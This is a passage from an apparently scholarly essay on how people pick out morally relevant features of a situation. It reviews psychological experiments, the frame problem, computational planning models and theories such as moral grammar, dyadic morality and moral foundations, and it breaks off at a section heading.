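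In *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016), Gantman and Van Bavel repeated the task and tested whether a desire for justice strengthens the effect. The moral words included "kill", "should" and "just", and the other words included "die", "could" and "even". Each string appeared for 40 milliseconds before a row of ampersands covered it. Seventy-nine students recognized 63 percent of the moral words and 58 percent of the others.

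Before the task, the students spent a minute looking at an advertisement showing the faces of eleven men wanted for murder. For about half of the students, the word "arrested" ran across two of the faces, and for the rest it ran across eight. In a second experiment, 85 students read an invented newspaper story about a homeless man who chases a mugger and dies of stab wounds. In the last line, the police had either caught the killer or not. This time the strings appeared for between 20 and 100 milliseconds, and the effect showed up at 40 to 60 milliseconds.

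| What the students had just seen | Moral words recognized | Other words recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Two of eleven men arrested | 61% | 53% |
| Eight of eleven men arrested | 65% | 62% |
| Killer still free | 79% | 69% |
| Killer caught | 71% | 66% |

In both experiments the gap between moral and other words was wider after the less just version, but the evidence for this difference is weak. In the first experiment the difference is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and Gantman and Van Bavel added 40 students after analysing the results of the first 39, which makes a chance finding more likely. The first experiment also fits the paper's title badly, because students who saw more arrests recognized slightly more moral words. The gap narrowed only because they did much better on the other words.

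The basic effect is more reliable. In *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?* (2015), the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl replicated it with a longer list of words, but they think it has nothing to do with morality. They attribute it to memory. Moral words are related to one another, so reading "crime" makes "punishment" easier to recognize a moment later. Any set of related words should then stand out in the same way, and they found that words about fashion and words about transport did. The objection is part of their broader case, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, against the idea that beliefs and desires directly change what people see.

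Gantman and Van Bavel replied that different processes can produce similar results. They objected that Firestone and Scholl had not randomly assigned people to the moral, fashion and transport experiments, and had compared the results only by eye. Firestone and Scholl had also reported averages showing that fashion and transport words made later ones easier to recognize, but had not reported the same averages for moral words. Gantman and Van Bavel added that "kill" and "just" have much less in common than "pilot" and "airport".

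Their 2016 experiments supply two further arguments. First, the effect changed with the number of arrests in two otherwise identical advertisements, which would be odd if related words explained everything. Second, among students who saw only two arrests, the effect appeared on the first trial, before any other word on the list could have helped. However, students who saw eight arrests showed no such effect, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory. All the students had also just spent a minute looking at an advertisement about murderers, which could bring "crime" to mind just as well as any word on the list could.

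Gantman and Van Bavel accept that memory for meanings plays some part, and that their method cannot fully separate seeing a word from having it readily in mind. So the experiments show that moral words are easier to recognize when they are barely visible, but it remains doubtful whether this is because they are moral.

The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for feature identification, because a word on a screen is not a feature of a situation. "Kill" should be equally easy to recognize whether the next words are "the lights" or describe a murder. And someone who sees the woman on the subway has no moral word to read.

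### What readers pick up from a story

Murphy, Wilde and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the automaticity of moral processing*, came closer to Blum's subway example by having people read about events. In one story, Jessica discovers her boyfriend physically abusing his daughter, and a friend urges her to report him to the police. In another, Valerie, who is married, has the opportunity to seduce her husband's best friend. Either story can end with the same sentence, in which the woman concludes that going ahead would be wrong. That is a bad decision for Jessica and a good one for Valerie, and changing "wrong" to "right" reverses both judgments.

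The final sentence is neither moral nor immoral on its own, so readers who slow down at a bad ending must have picked up something from earlier in the story. The 72 participants read 24 such stories, mixed with 24 that had no moral theme, one sentence at a time, and nobody mentioned morality to them. They took longer to read immoral endings than moral ones.

Two thirds of the participants also had to remember either three letters or six digits while they read. Remembering six digits slowed reading from about 2.6 seconds a sentence to 3.3, but the extra time people spent on immoral endings did not change detectably. Murphy and colleagues infer that readers take in the moral side of a story efficiently, without elaborate reasoning. The inference is reasonable, though with only about 24 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest change.

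Why the readers slowed down is less clear. They may have judged the ending morally wrong, or merely found it surprising, since most people expect a character in Jessica's position to call the police. Murphy and colleagues point out that their data do not show what readers were processing. They also cannot tell whether readers relied on their own values or on their knowledge of what others consider right.

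These cases are also pre-packaged. Jessica's story is five or six sentences long, and one of them describes the abuse of a child. No reader had to pick out the abuse from dozens of duller facts, as Joan had to pick out the woman's discomfort.

### Fast, variable and unexplained

Brain recordings support the idea that some of this happens quickly, though the timing varies between studies. Gantman, Devraj-Kizuk and colleagues (2020), in *The time-course of moral perception*, again found that people recognize moral words more readily. The brain response that distinguished those words came late and was of a kind that researchers associate with extra attention. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025) reports a similar late response, between 400 and 800 milliseconds after a morally charged word, and an earlier one. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, found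 an early response only to immoral stimuli, and its size did not depend on whether the stimuli were relevant to the participants' task.

People also differ in how they respond to moral information. In *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing*, an early brain response was larger for moral than for neutral words only among participants who were more sensitive to harm and care. Blum and Herman would expect this sort of difference, but the study tested single words and doesn't show that upbringing produced it.

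The same person can look at the same act in different ways. Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012) had people evaluate a wide variety of actions, sometimes morally and sometimes for how practical or pleasant they were. The moral evaluations were faster and more extreme, and people could switch between moral and non-moral evaluation from one trial to the next. So what people notice probably depends on both the scene and the question they have in mind. John might have seen the woman's discomfort if he had boarded the train wondering whether anyone needed his seat.

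A computational account would have to turn all this into a procedure, which the experiments were not designed to supply. In the studies of words and stories, the researchers first sorted the material into moral and non-moral, or moral and immoral, and then measured how people responded to the difference. Murphy and colleagues knew which of Jessica's decisions was the bad one from reading the story, so they relied on the ability that a computational account is supposed to explain. To predict that Joan will notice the woman's discomfort, a theory would have to start with everything in the car, including the passengers, advertisements, coats and bags, nearly all of which Joan is right to ignore.

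## Finding what is relevant without checking everything

Joan cannot discover the woman's discomfort by checking whether every fact about the subway car matters, because there are far too many facts to check before she gets off in a few stops. But it is hard to see how she could dismiss a fact as irrelevant without considering it at least briefly. AI researchers ran into this difficulty when they tried to build machines that act sensibly, and philosophers discuss it as the *frame problem*.

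### From logic to robots

The term first applied to a narrower problem. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were using logic to describe how actions change the world. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, illustrates their method with a lamp. One axiom states that pressing the switch changes the lamp's illumination, and another that selling the lamp changes its owner. Neither implies that pressing the switch leaves the owner unchanged, so a programmer has to add another axiom for that. With a hundred actions and a thousand changeable facts, the programmer might need up to 100,000 axioms, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

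Logicians have since found compact ways to express that facts persist unless an action changes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* describes this technical version as "more-or-less solved". Philosophers had meanwhile borrowed the name for the broader question of how a mind works out which of its many beliefs are relevant to what it is doing. Lormand thinks the two problems are only superficially related. He may be right, but Joan faces the broader one.

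Daniel Dennett explained this problem in 1984 with a story about robots. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come with it. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, ignoring thousands of them one by one, until the bomb goes off.

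An instruction such as "consider only the morally relevant facts" would fail for the same reason, because following it means sorting the facts first. A designer also cannot save time by ruling out whole kinds of fact in advance. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any belief may turn out to bear on any other, so a fact about plants could help settle a question about stars. Even the direction in which a toilet door opens can be morally relevant if someone in a wheelchair needs to use the toilet.

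### How fast the combinations grow

Facts can also matter jointly. In Herman's museum example, neither the late hour nor the back door means much alone, but together they suggest a theft. Checking facts one at a time would miss this, and checking every combination soon takes too long, because *n* facts form 2ⁿ combinations. At a billion combinations a second, a computer would need about a thousandth of a second for twenty facts, 13 days for fifty, and 40 trillion years for a hundred.

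Planning several steps ahead causes a similar combinatorial explosion. A game with about thirty options at each of sixty turns has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences (*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, 2026).

The search is easy to shrink if we assume that no more than three facts ever matter jointly. A hundred facts then form only 166,750 groups, which a laptop could list almost instantly. A person who checked ten groups a second would still need more than four and a half hours, so Joan can't be doing even this smaller search. The laptop would also need a test for which groups matter and someone to supply the hundred facts. The shopping bags alone have a colour, a weight, a brand, a distance from the door and many other properties.

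### Whether people follow represented principles

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons apply the frame problem to ethics in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any fact may turn out to be morally relevant, and its importance may depend on everything else about the case.
2. If people found the relevant facts by applying programmable rules to mental representations, they would have to search through far more than they have time for.
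3. People do find the relevant facts, usually quickly.
4. So people do not find them by following such rules, and they can master morality without consulting represented principles.
5. So there is less reason to expect that exceptionless principles could capture all of morality.

Horgan had already developed an alternative with John Tienson. They propose that background information built into the structure of a person's mind can shape a judgment without the person representing it at the time. Marr's cash register, for example, contains no statement of the laws of addition, but its cogs turn in accordance with them. Joan's upbringing could similarly have made her quick to see discomfort without giving her a principle to consult.

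The premise that any fact may be relevant is plausible about morality, but less plausible about what people respond to. Fodor's main example was science, where researchers may take decades to discover that one field bears on another, whereas Joan has half a minute. If she responds only to a limited range of familiar cues, she has much less to search through, but she will sometimes miss something unusual that matters.

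The premise about searching seems to assume that the mind goes through facts one at a time. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggested otherwise, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) includes their proposal in its history of the frame problem. Their proposal draws on global workspace theory, in which many specialized processes run at once and compete for the mind's attention. One process might respond to strained faces, and no central process would have to consider and reject the advertisements. This would explain how people notice relevant features so quickly, but not why the strained face gets Joan's attention while a ringing phone gets John's.

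People are also less successful than the argument suggests, as John shows. But respondents in the queue studies handled unfamiliar reasons for cutting in line without training, so their success still needs explaining.

A program can exist even where there are no such rules, as the cash register and Guarini's network both show. Horgan and Tienson can reply that the rules for a network's individual units need not correspond to any rules about what the network represents, such as killing or self-defence. That would disappoint anyone hoping to write human morality down as a set of principles, but the steps of a computational account don't have to be in moral terms.

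The final step of the argument moves from how people find relevant facts to what makes them relevant. People catch balls without solving equations of motion, yet those equations still describe the ball's motion. Similarly, there could be exact moral principles that nobody uses. Horgan and Timmons claim only that the frame problem "bodes well" for their view of morality, and the argument supports little more than that.

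### Choosing a simplified picture

People may avoid an impossible search through every detail by planning with a simplified picture of the situation. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for what the picture should leave out. In its example, someone plans to pull a coffee table across a living room without thinking about the couch, and backs into it. The plan would have worked in the room the person pictured, which had no couch.

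Ho and colleagues use the word *construal* for the set of causes and effects that a person takes into account, such as the fact that walking into the couch stops you. They define its value as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here *c* is the construal, and π_c is the plan that would be best if the world were as *c* depicts it. U(π_c) is how well that plan turns out in the real world, and C(c) is the number of causes and effects in *c*. A detail is therefore worth including only if it improves the plan enough to outweigh the effort of keeping it in mind.

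The test used mazes in which people steered a dot around obstacles with arrow keys. The model deducts one point for each move and one for each obstacle in the construal. In an invented example, a maze has two obstacles and the best route takes 14 moves. Overlooking the near obstacle adds six moves, and overlooking the far one adds none.

| Obstacles in the construal | Moves | Value |
|---|---|---|
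| Neither | 20 | −20 |
| Near one only | 14 | −15 |
| Far one only | 20 | −21 |
| Both | 14 | −16 |

The best construal contains the near obstacle and omits the far one.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles the model would include. Being close to the route could explain that, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but still affected which route was best. The obstacles disappeared after the first move, so people had to plan ahead. Afterwards, 78 people saw pairs of obstacles and picked the one they thought had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

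The researchers also tested whether people simply remember whatever they have looked at or passed. They had 88 other people look at the same patterns while waiting for a red dot to appear, and 80 more follow a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. Neither group had to plan, and their memories did not fully account for what the planners remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people hovered over them with the mouse, and people tended to uncover the ones the model would include. Ho and colleagues also compared an extended version of the model with ten alternative predictors, including distance and step-by-step search. On all nine measures, dropping the model from the analysis worsened the fit the most or second most of any predictor.

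There is good evidence that a formula can predict what people ignore. The model also explains why the same obstacle is relevant in one maze and not in another, which is one of the four requirements for a unified account.

The model applies quite naturally to the subway case. If John cares only about resting until his stop, the woman's discomfort makes no difference to his best plan, and the model leaves it out. If Joan also cares how other passengers are doing, the discomfort changes her best plan, and the model includes it. But this explanation depends on what each of them cares about, which the model takes as given. A construal simplifies only what leads to what, while the utility function, which specifies how good each outcome is, stays complete and fixed.

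That is a serious limitation, because many morally relevant features don't cause anything the planner needs to predict. If the person who lent you a book had stolen it, the theft might not change what happens when you return it, but it does change whether returning it would be good. A modeller would have to put the theft into the utility function, and so would have to identify it as relevant beforehand.

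The model doesn't explain how people choose a construal either. Ho and colleagues tried all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles in each maze, worked out the best plan for each subset and scored that plan in the real maze. With a hundred facts, trying every subset would be the 40-trillion-year search. The scoring also uses every obstacle, including those the winning construal omits, so the calculation resembles Dennett's last robot. The researchers say they are not describing people's mental processes, and they leave the question of how people find good construals to later work. In Marr's terms, they have specified the problem and what a good solution looks like, but not the procedure for finding one.

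### Which options come to mind

In *How We Know What Not to Think* (2019), Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman suggest something closer to a procedure, though it selects options rather than facts. They argue that people usually consider only a few of the things they could do, mainly ones that are likely and have generally turned out well. A quick, general sense of an option's value brings it to mind, and people then reason more slowly to compare those few options in the case at hand.

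This would explain why immoral options seldom come to mind. The sick concert-goer might think of going to the front or running outside, but probably not of dragging someone out of the cubicle. In a 2017 study by Phillips and Cushman, adults who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible than adults who had time to reflect, which suggests that people leave such acts out of the possibilities they consider by default.

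A similar process might bring features to mind. Pain, lies and children in danger have mattered in many past cases, so people could think of them first without searching. The theory would then predict that people tend to overlook the toilet door on the rare occasion when it matters. But this idea extrapolates from work on options, and general value can't be the whole explanation. Breaking a car window is usually a bad idea, yet it comes to mind when a child is locked in a hot car, so people must already have picked out the child and the heat.

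Options and features may also depend on each other. If standing up never occurs to John, the woman's discomfort has no bearing on any choice he is considering. But standing up may never occur to him because he hasn't noticed that she is uncomfortable.

### How much a moral problem demands

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat moral reasoning as a matter of spending limited resources well. They describe the demands of a moral problem along two dimensions. *Breadth* is the number of parties someone represents separately, plus the number of links through which one party affects another. *Depth* is how many steps ahead the person works out the consequences. In their simplified cost model, breadth *b* and depth *H* have to satisfy

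αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where *B* is the budget and α, β and *p* are constants. Greater breadth therefore leaves less for depth.

Suppose that in the concert queue example α, β and *p* all equal 1 and the budget is 33. Representing the sick person and the five people in the queue separately, with a link from the sick person to each of the others, gives a breadth of 11 and leaves enough of the budget to look two steps ahead. Treating the queue as a single party reduces the breadth to 3 and allows ten steps. But the model requires people who are grouped together to receive the same treatment, so the parent whose small child cannot hold on must be treated like everyone else in the queue.

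Looking only a short way ahead can be just as harmful. In the paper's example, a moderator of an online network can sanction two extremists, or those two and a user who connects them to moderates. Sanctioning all three scores better at two steps ahead (−0.088 against −0.297) but worse at ten, after resentment has had time to build (−0.715 against −0.581).

Kanwal and colleagues suggest that moral theories are ways of allocating limited thinking. Utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare, consider many people. Contractualists, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person it affects, consider fewer people in more depth. Kanwal and colleagues admit that these descriptions are caricatures.

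Their framework helps explain how two people with the same values can notice different things. It doesn't explain how either of them finds the relevant features, because it starts from a graph whose nodes are, by definition, the morally relevant entities, and it assumes that the welfare function is known. A rule then divides the budget between breadth and depth, but the framework doesn't count the computation needed to run that rule. A person in a hurry would have to spend time on that decision too.

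### Whether relevance can be computed at all

These models may all leave out the same step because no algorithm can perform it, as Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. Relevance realization is the process by which a living thing picks out what matters to it, and they think that even bacteria do it. In their account, organisms live in a "large world", where problems do not arrive already defined, while an algorithm works in a "small world", where its programmer has settled what kinds of thing there are. A chess program, for example, does not have to work out whether the colour of the table matters.

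They argue that heuristics, or rules of thumb, cannot solve this problem. A heuristic reduces the search only after someone has recognized what kind of situation they are in, which already requires picking out relevant features. Kwon and colleagues face this difficulty in practice when they ask how to select the right model for a case. Searching for the best way to limit the search doesn't help either, because that search would need its own limits, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant, and that relevant features share no essential property.

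They argue that relevance depends on goals, and that an organism's goals ultimately come from having to keep itself alive. Its goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it continually reshape one another, so nobody could specify them all in advance, as a program requires.

The regress stops as soon as some procedure runs without anyone having to choose it. A baby, for example, looks at a face without first searching for the best way to limit its attention. Jaeger and colleagues would say that a program's starting points come from its programmer, but evolution and upbringing supplied many of ours. People still disagree about whether a program that learns could revise its starting points as freely as a person can. The regress doesn't settle that question, and neither does the absence of a common property, since a program can classify things by comparing them with examples.

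Jaeger and colleagues also accept that algorithms can simulate relevance realization to some extent, and deny only that an algorithm could capture it completely. A partial simulation can be enough for a psychologist who wants to predict which facts people pick out in a subway car. The prediction might be good even if the program has no goals of its own and fails in some situations no one has thought of.

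Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI for decades, thought that people never face the problem. Physics World quotes his claim that an approach based on Martin Heidegger's philosophy "shows why it doesn't occur". On this view, people are already involved in what they are doing, and things strike them as seats to take or people to avoid without their first filtering neutral facts. That sounds right as a description of riding the subway, but John is as familiar with it as Joan and still misses the woman's discomfort.

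*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* agrees with Vervaeke that real-world intelligence requires a sense of what is relevant, and attributes that sense to values. If so, John and Joan may notice different things because they value different things. But someone can value other people's comfort without knowing that a tight grip on a bag is a sign of discomfort. Recognizing that sign requires further heuristics, and the paper notes that heuristics tend to depend strongly on the type of problem. A complete account might then be a large collection of accounts, each for one type of problem, and the problem of choosing among them would remain unsolved.

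Large language models may be the best evidence that a program can deal with relevance across many subjects. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that they reason well about so many topics because language has already made the problem smaller. Writers record the facts that people care about and leave out most of the rest. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes about 2.5.

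If Rothschild is right, critics such as Jaeger and colleagues have underestimated what programs can do once people have described the world in words. But his explanation also lets these critics reply that the people who wrote the text had already left out much of what was irrelevant. A written description of the subway car, for example, will mention the woman's discomfort only if its writer noticed it.

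## Theories that name the relevant features in advance

The search would be much shorter if people entered each situation already looking for a few kinds of thing. Joan could then ignore the coats and advertisements in the subway car. Several theories in moral psychology specify what people look for, such as forbidden acts, harm to somebody vulnerable, or ways of cooperating.

Each theory also needs a way to detect the features on its list and to handle cases where one of them makes no difference.

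### Moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail models his theory of moral judgment on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory of language. English speakers can tell that "the dog chased him" is a sentence and "dog him the chased" is not, though few could state the rule. Chomsky attributes this ability to unconscious knowledge of grammar, some of it innate. Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) proposes that people unconsciously convert a story into a structured description, and that moral rules apply to that description.

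Mikhail's main examples are *trolley problems*. In the switch case, a runaway train is about to kill five men, and a bystander can throw a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by throwing a man into the train's path. The conversion goes roughly like this:

1. Put the events in order of time.
2. Work out which events cause which.
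3. Mark the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
4. Work out what the bystander intends. The story doesn't mention this, so people assume that he is aiming at the good effect. Whatever has to happen for him to reach that goal is a means, and any other result is a side effect.
5. Compare the events with known wrongs. *Battery* is, roughly, harmful touching without consent, and *homicide* is killing a person.

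In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, Mikhail (2017) draws the results as trees. The trunk runs from the first act through the means to the end, and side effects branch off it.

| Part of the tree | Footbridge | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Touching the man (battery), throwing him (battery), causing the train to hit him (battery) | Throwing the switch, turning the train |
| End | Preventing the train from killing the five | Preventing the train from killing the five |
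| Side effects | The man's death (homicide) | The train hitting the man (battery), his death (homicide) |

In the switch case, the five are safe as soon as the train turns, before it hits anyone. In the footbridge case, they are safe only after the train hits the man, so hitting him is a means of saving them. The death is a side effect in both cases, because the footbridge plan would still work if the man stopped the train and survived. The cases therefore differ in whether battery is a means, not in whether killing is. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, a sufficiently good end can justify harm as a side effect, but not harm that someone intends as a means.

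Forty people's verdicts differed sharply between the two cases, with most accepting the switch and rejecting the footbridge. The statistic Mikhail reports corresponds to an association of about 0.85, where 1 would mean the case completely determined the verdict. Some people couldn't explain their answers (one wrote, "I just chose my gut response"), as we would expect if the conversion is unconscious.

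The same analysis applies outside trolley cases. In a diverse group that Mikhail questioned, 90 percent thought it permissible to divert the trolley, while 92 percent thought it wrong for a surgeon to cut up a healthy person for organs that would save several patients. The surgeon, like someone who pushes a man off the footbridge, would be committing battery as a means of saving others.

The psychologist Joshua Greene offered a different explanation, that emotion drives the verdicts. He based this on a 2001 brain-scanning study in which he and his colleagues found that "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge, activated areas associated with emotion. Mikhail, in *Any Animal Whatever*, objects that 22 of the 25 personal scenarios describe what a lawyer would recognize as battery or murder. Two more involve rape and sexual battery, and the last is a negligent failure to rescue.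 He also argues that a theory based on emotion still has to explain what the emotion responds to. If a push upsets people because it is a battery, they must have detected the battery first.

That is a good reply, but the overlap also makes Mikhail's case less certain. When nearly every scenario with close physical contact also involves a crime, the results don't show whether people are responding to the contact or to the crime.

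Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, uses Mikhail's findings to test several claims implicit in Ross's theory of duties, and concludes that the findings at least partly support it. The train hits a man in both of Mikhail's cases, and his trees, unlike Ross's list, explain why this matters more in one of them. This partly meets the requirement that an account explain why a feature counts in one case and not in another.

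### Where the intentions come from

The assumption that the bystander is aiming at the good effect matters because the same events would follow if he hated the man on the side track. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) tested whether people assume this. Some participants read only that a man threw the switch, others that he wanted to save the people on the main track, and others that he wanted to kill whoever was on the side track. They then chose between two explanations of why he did it, to save or to kill.

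In the first experiment, throwing the switch saved five people and killed one. Participants may have reasoned that anyone who wanted deaths would have left the train alone, so in the second experiment throwing the switch saved one person and killed five.

| What people read about his intention | Five saved, one killed: he meant to save | Five saved, one killed: permissible | One saved, five killed: he meant to save | One saved, five killed: permissible |
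|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 72% | 95% | 30% |
| He wanted to save | 98% | 78% | 98% | 35% |
| He wanted to kill | 33% | 49% | 18% | 18% |

People who read nothing about his intention answered almost exactly like those who read that it was good. The second experiment also shows that good intentions aren't enough to make an act seem acceptable, since most participants thought killing five to save one was wrong even though they believed he meant to save the one.

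A third experiment tested 133 children, nearly all between three and six, with a story in which a girl puts up a gate. The gate keeps a squirrel away from five children's cookies but sends it towards another child's. When the story left out the girl's intention, 66 percent of the children said she had not made that child sad on purpose. The figure was 60 percent when she wanted to protect the five cookies, and 14 percent when she wanted the squirrel to eat the other child's.

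So the presumption appears early, but it isn't necessarily innate. Levine and colleagues note that most of the children came from stable, nonviolent homes, where they may have learned to expect good intentions.

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) gives a procedure for working out an agent's intentions. It represents a decision as a network that links the agent's choices to their effects, and the effects to how much the agent values them. The agent intended an outcome if deleting it from the network changes the agent's best plan.

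In the switch case, the bystander would still throw the switch if the one man's death were deleted, but he would have no reason to if the five men were deleted. So he intended to save the five, and the one death is a side effect. In the loop track variant, the side track leads back to the main one, and the train will hit the five unless hitting the man on the loop stops it. The procedure classifies hitting him as intended and killing him as unintended, which matches the footbridge tree.

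The model can also evaluate several acts together. Suppose that throwing a switch sends the train away from one person and towards five, but a second switch can then divert it onto an empty track. The first throw looks terrible on its own, but the model treats both throws as one plan that saves everyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to accept this plan, but they didn't ask participants about it.

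They did ask 100 people about eleven versions of the ordinary switch case, with one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, on each track. The model combines two scores:

permissibility = 0.8*I* + 0.2*L*

Here *I* = 1/(1 + e^(−7(0.3 − *p*))), where *p* is the probability that the agent meant to harm someone, and *L* = 1/(1 + e^(−0.3*d*)), where *d* is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. In a case with five saved and one killed, the result is 0.80 if an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent wanted the one man dead, and 0.31 if the chance is 50 percent. If the numbers saved and killed were equal but the chance stayed at 10 percent, the result would fall only from 0.80 to 0.74. In practice, a worse balance of lives also increases suspicion, because killing two people to save one makes observers wonder what the agent wanted.

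The model's output correlated with the average answers at 0.97 using five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 using three. The researchers fitted the model to answers they already had, so these correlations are weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new kinds of case. The parameters include low prior probabilities that the agent wants people dead, so the model, like Mikhail's, starts by presuming good intent.

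Unlike Guarini's network and the queue model, these two theories specify how people get from the events stated in a story to the intention, a morally relevant feature that isn't stated. But both theories start from a description that the researchers have already structured. Mikhail drew the trees himself, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose what to put in their networks.

Levine and colleagues give an example that shows how much this leaves out. When you raise your hand to answer a question, you also catch the eye of the student behind you, hit somebody who has just stood up, make a small breeze and increase the number of raised hands by one. An observer immediately notices the signal and perhaps the blow, but never considers the breeze. The experiments are about how people choose among effects they have already noticed, and the researchers explicitly set aside why those effects stand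 out.

The theories also cover only some kinds of case. The distinction between ends, means and side effects applies well beyond trolley problems. Mikhail lists areas of law that use it, including torture, the laws of war, hearsay and taxes on charitable gifts. But it is less useful in the concert queue, where the others' longer wait is a side effect whether the person at the front is about to be sick or merely impatient, so the tree doesn't separate the two cases.

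Intention also doesn't always matter to the same degree. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, discusses when a wrongdoer's intentions shape moral judgment and notes that the other person's mind matters too, including whether they consented and can suffer. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, reports that the relative importance of intentions and outcomes seems to vary across contexts and people, and that some scholars consider this a major difference between cultures. *Can We Understand Moral Thinking?* (2018) reports that people care less about intentions when an act is disgusting, and that nobody at the time knew how to program that sensitivity into a machine. A moral grammar could include a rule for this, but it would need a way to detect which acts are disgusting.

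### An agent, a victim and some harm

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein propose a much shorter list. According to their theory of *dyadic morality*, people compare every situation with one template, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable *patient*, someone who can suffer. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes the template as fuzzy, so a situation can match it more or less closely. Two people can use the same template and still disagree because only one of them sees harm.

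Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, turns the theory into equations. He claims only to formalize it, and offers no new evidence that it is true. His formula for perceived wrongness is

W = k(A × P × H)^α

*A* is how intentional the agent seems, *P* is how vulnerable the patient seems, and *H* is how far the act seems to cause harm. The constant *k* reflects how outrageous people find that kind of act, and *α* reflects how sensitive a community is to wrongdoing. If both constants are 1 and someone deliberately kicks a dog, with *A*, *P* and *H* at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the wrongness is 0.65. If the kick was almost entirely accidental and *A* is 0.1, the wrongness falls to 0.07. Kicking a rock scores zero because a rock can't suffer, so *P* is zero.

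Three further processes adjust the inputs:

- *Typecasting*: people who see someone as a powerful agent find it harder to see them as a victim, and vice versa. This is why a villain's unhappy childhood may win little sympathy.
- *Completion*: people fill in a missing part of the template. If an act seems to have no victim, they supply one, such as society. If suffering has no obvious cause, they may blame the government or fate.
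- *Inference from outcomes*: people treat bad results as evidence of intention. In a well-known experiment, a company boss who cares only about profit starts a programme that he knows will affect the environment. People say that he harmed it intentionally, but not that he helped it intentionally when the side effect is good.

The last process seems to contradict the presumption of good intent. One explanation is that people were asked different questions. Levine and colleagues asked about the agent's purpose, and someone can harm the environment intentionally without doing anything *in order to* harm it. The boss also says that he doesn't care, while the man at the switch says nothing. A complete account would still have to specify when people presume good intent.

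If *H* counts only harm that actually happens, Varshney's formula gives zero wrongness for an assassin who fires at someone and misses. He could let *H* include harm that nearly happened, but then the formula would need a rule for what counts as "nearly". He also writes typecasting as *A* ∝ 1/*P*, reusing the symbols for the agent's intentionality and the patient's vulnerability in the wrongness formula. Read literally, this makes *A* × *P* constant, so neither intentionality nor vulnerability would affect the result. His examples show that he means the trade-off to apply within one person, so typecasting needs its own symbols.

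More important for feature identification, the algebra can be applied only after someone has identified the agent, the patient and the harm. Varshney proposes that a large language model do this and also estimate the degrees. That may work in practice, but the account would then rely on another system for the step we want explained.

The theory covers cases as different as queue-jumping, lying and unfair kidney allocation, since all of them can harm somebody. It also predicts that people will make some errors by seeing victims who aren't there. But its breadth depends on a very flexible idea of harm. If "society" can be the victim, someone could probably fit almost any act to the template.

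### Several foundations

*Moral foundations theory*, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, says that people look for several kinds of morally relevant features, not only harm. Barrett lists the usual domains as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A suffering child might trigger concern about harm, and the desecration of a corpse concern about purity. Haidt compares the domains to taste receptors. Everyone has the same kinds, but a culture can train people to respond to some more than others.

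With the theory's original questionnaire, researchers come unusually close to asking people about relevance. In half of its thirty main questions, people say how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. An extra item, whether someone was good at math, has no bearing on right and wrong and is included to catch people who aren't paying attention.

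The revised questionnaire, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, has 36 statements and asks how well each one describes the person answering. The largest of its three studies had 3,902 participants in 19 populations. It supported splitting fairness in two, so there are now six foundations:

- care
- equality
- proportionality, or rewarding people according to what they contribute
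- loyalty
- authority
- purity

The split makes sense because someone can believe that hard workers should earn more and reject the idea that everyone should earn the same. It also shows that the list is provisional, and later data might lead researchers to divide another foundation.

These studies provide good evidence that people differ in what they say they value. They provide much less evidence about how people notice features in a particular case. John could sincerely report that other people's suffering matters a great deal to him. The questionnaire supplies the considerations and asks how he feels about them in general. (Researchers now put such questionnaires to language models too.)

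Moral foundations theory covers many kinds of case and predicts broad differences between people, but it doesn't specify how a scene triggers one foundation rather than another. For example, the claim that purity responds to degradation can't be applied to a description of a scene until someone defines degradation.

### Ways of cooperating

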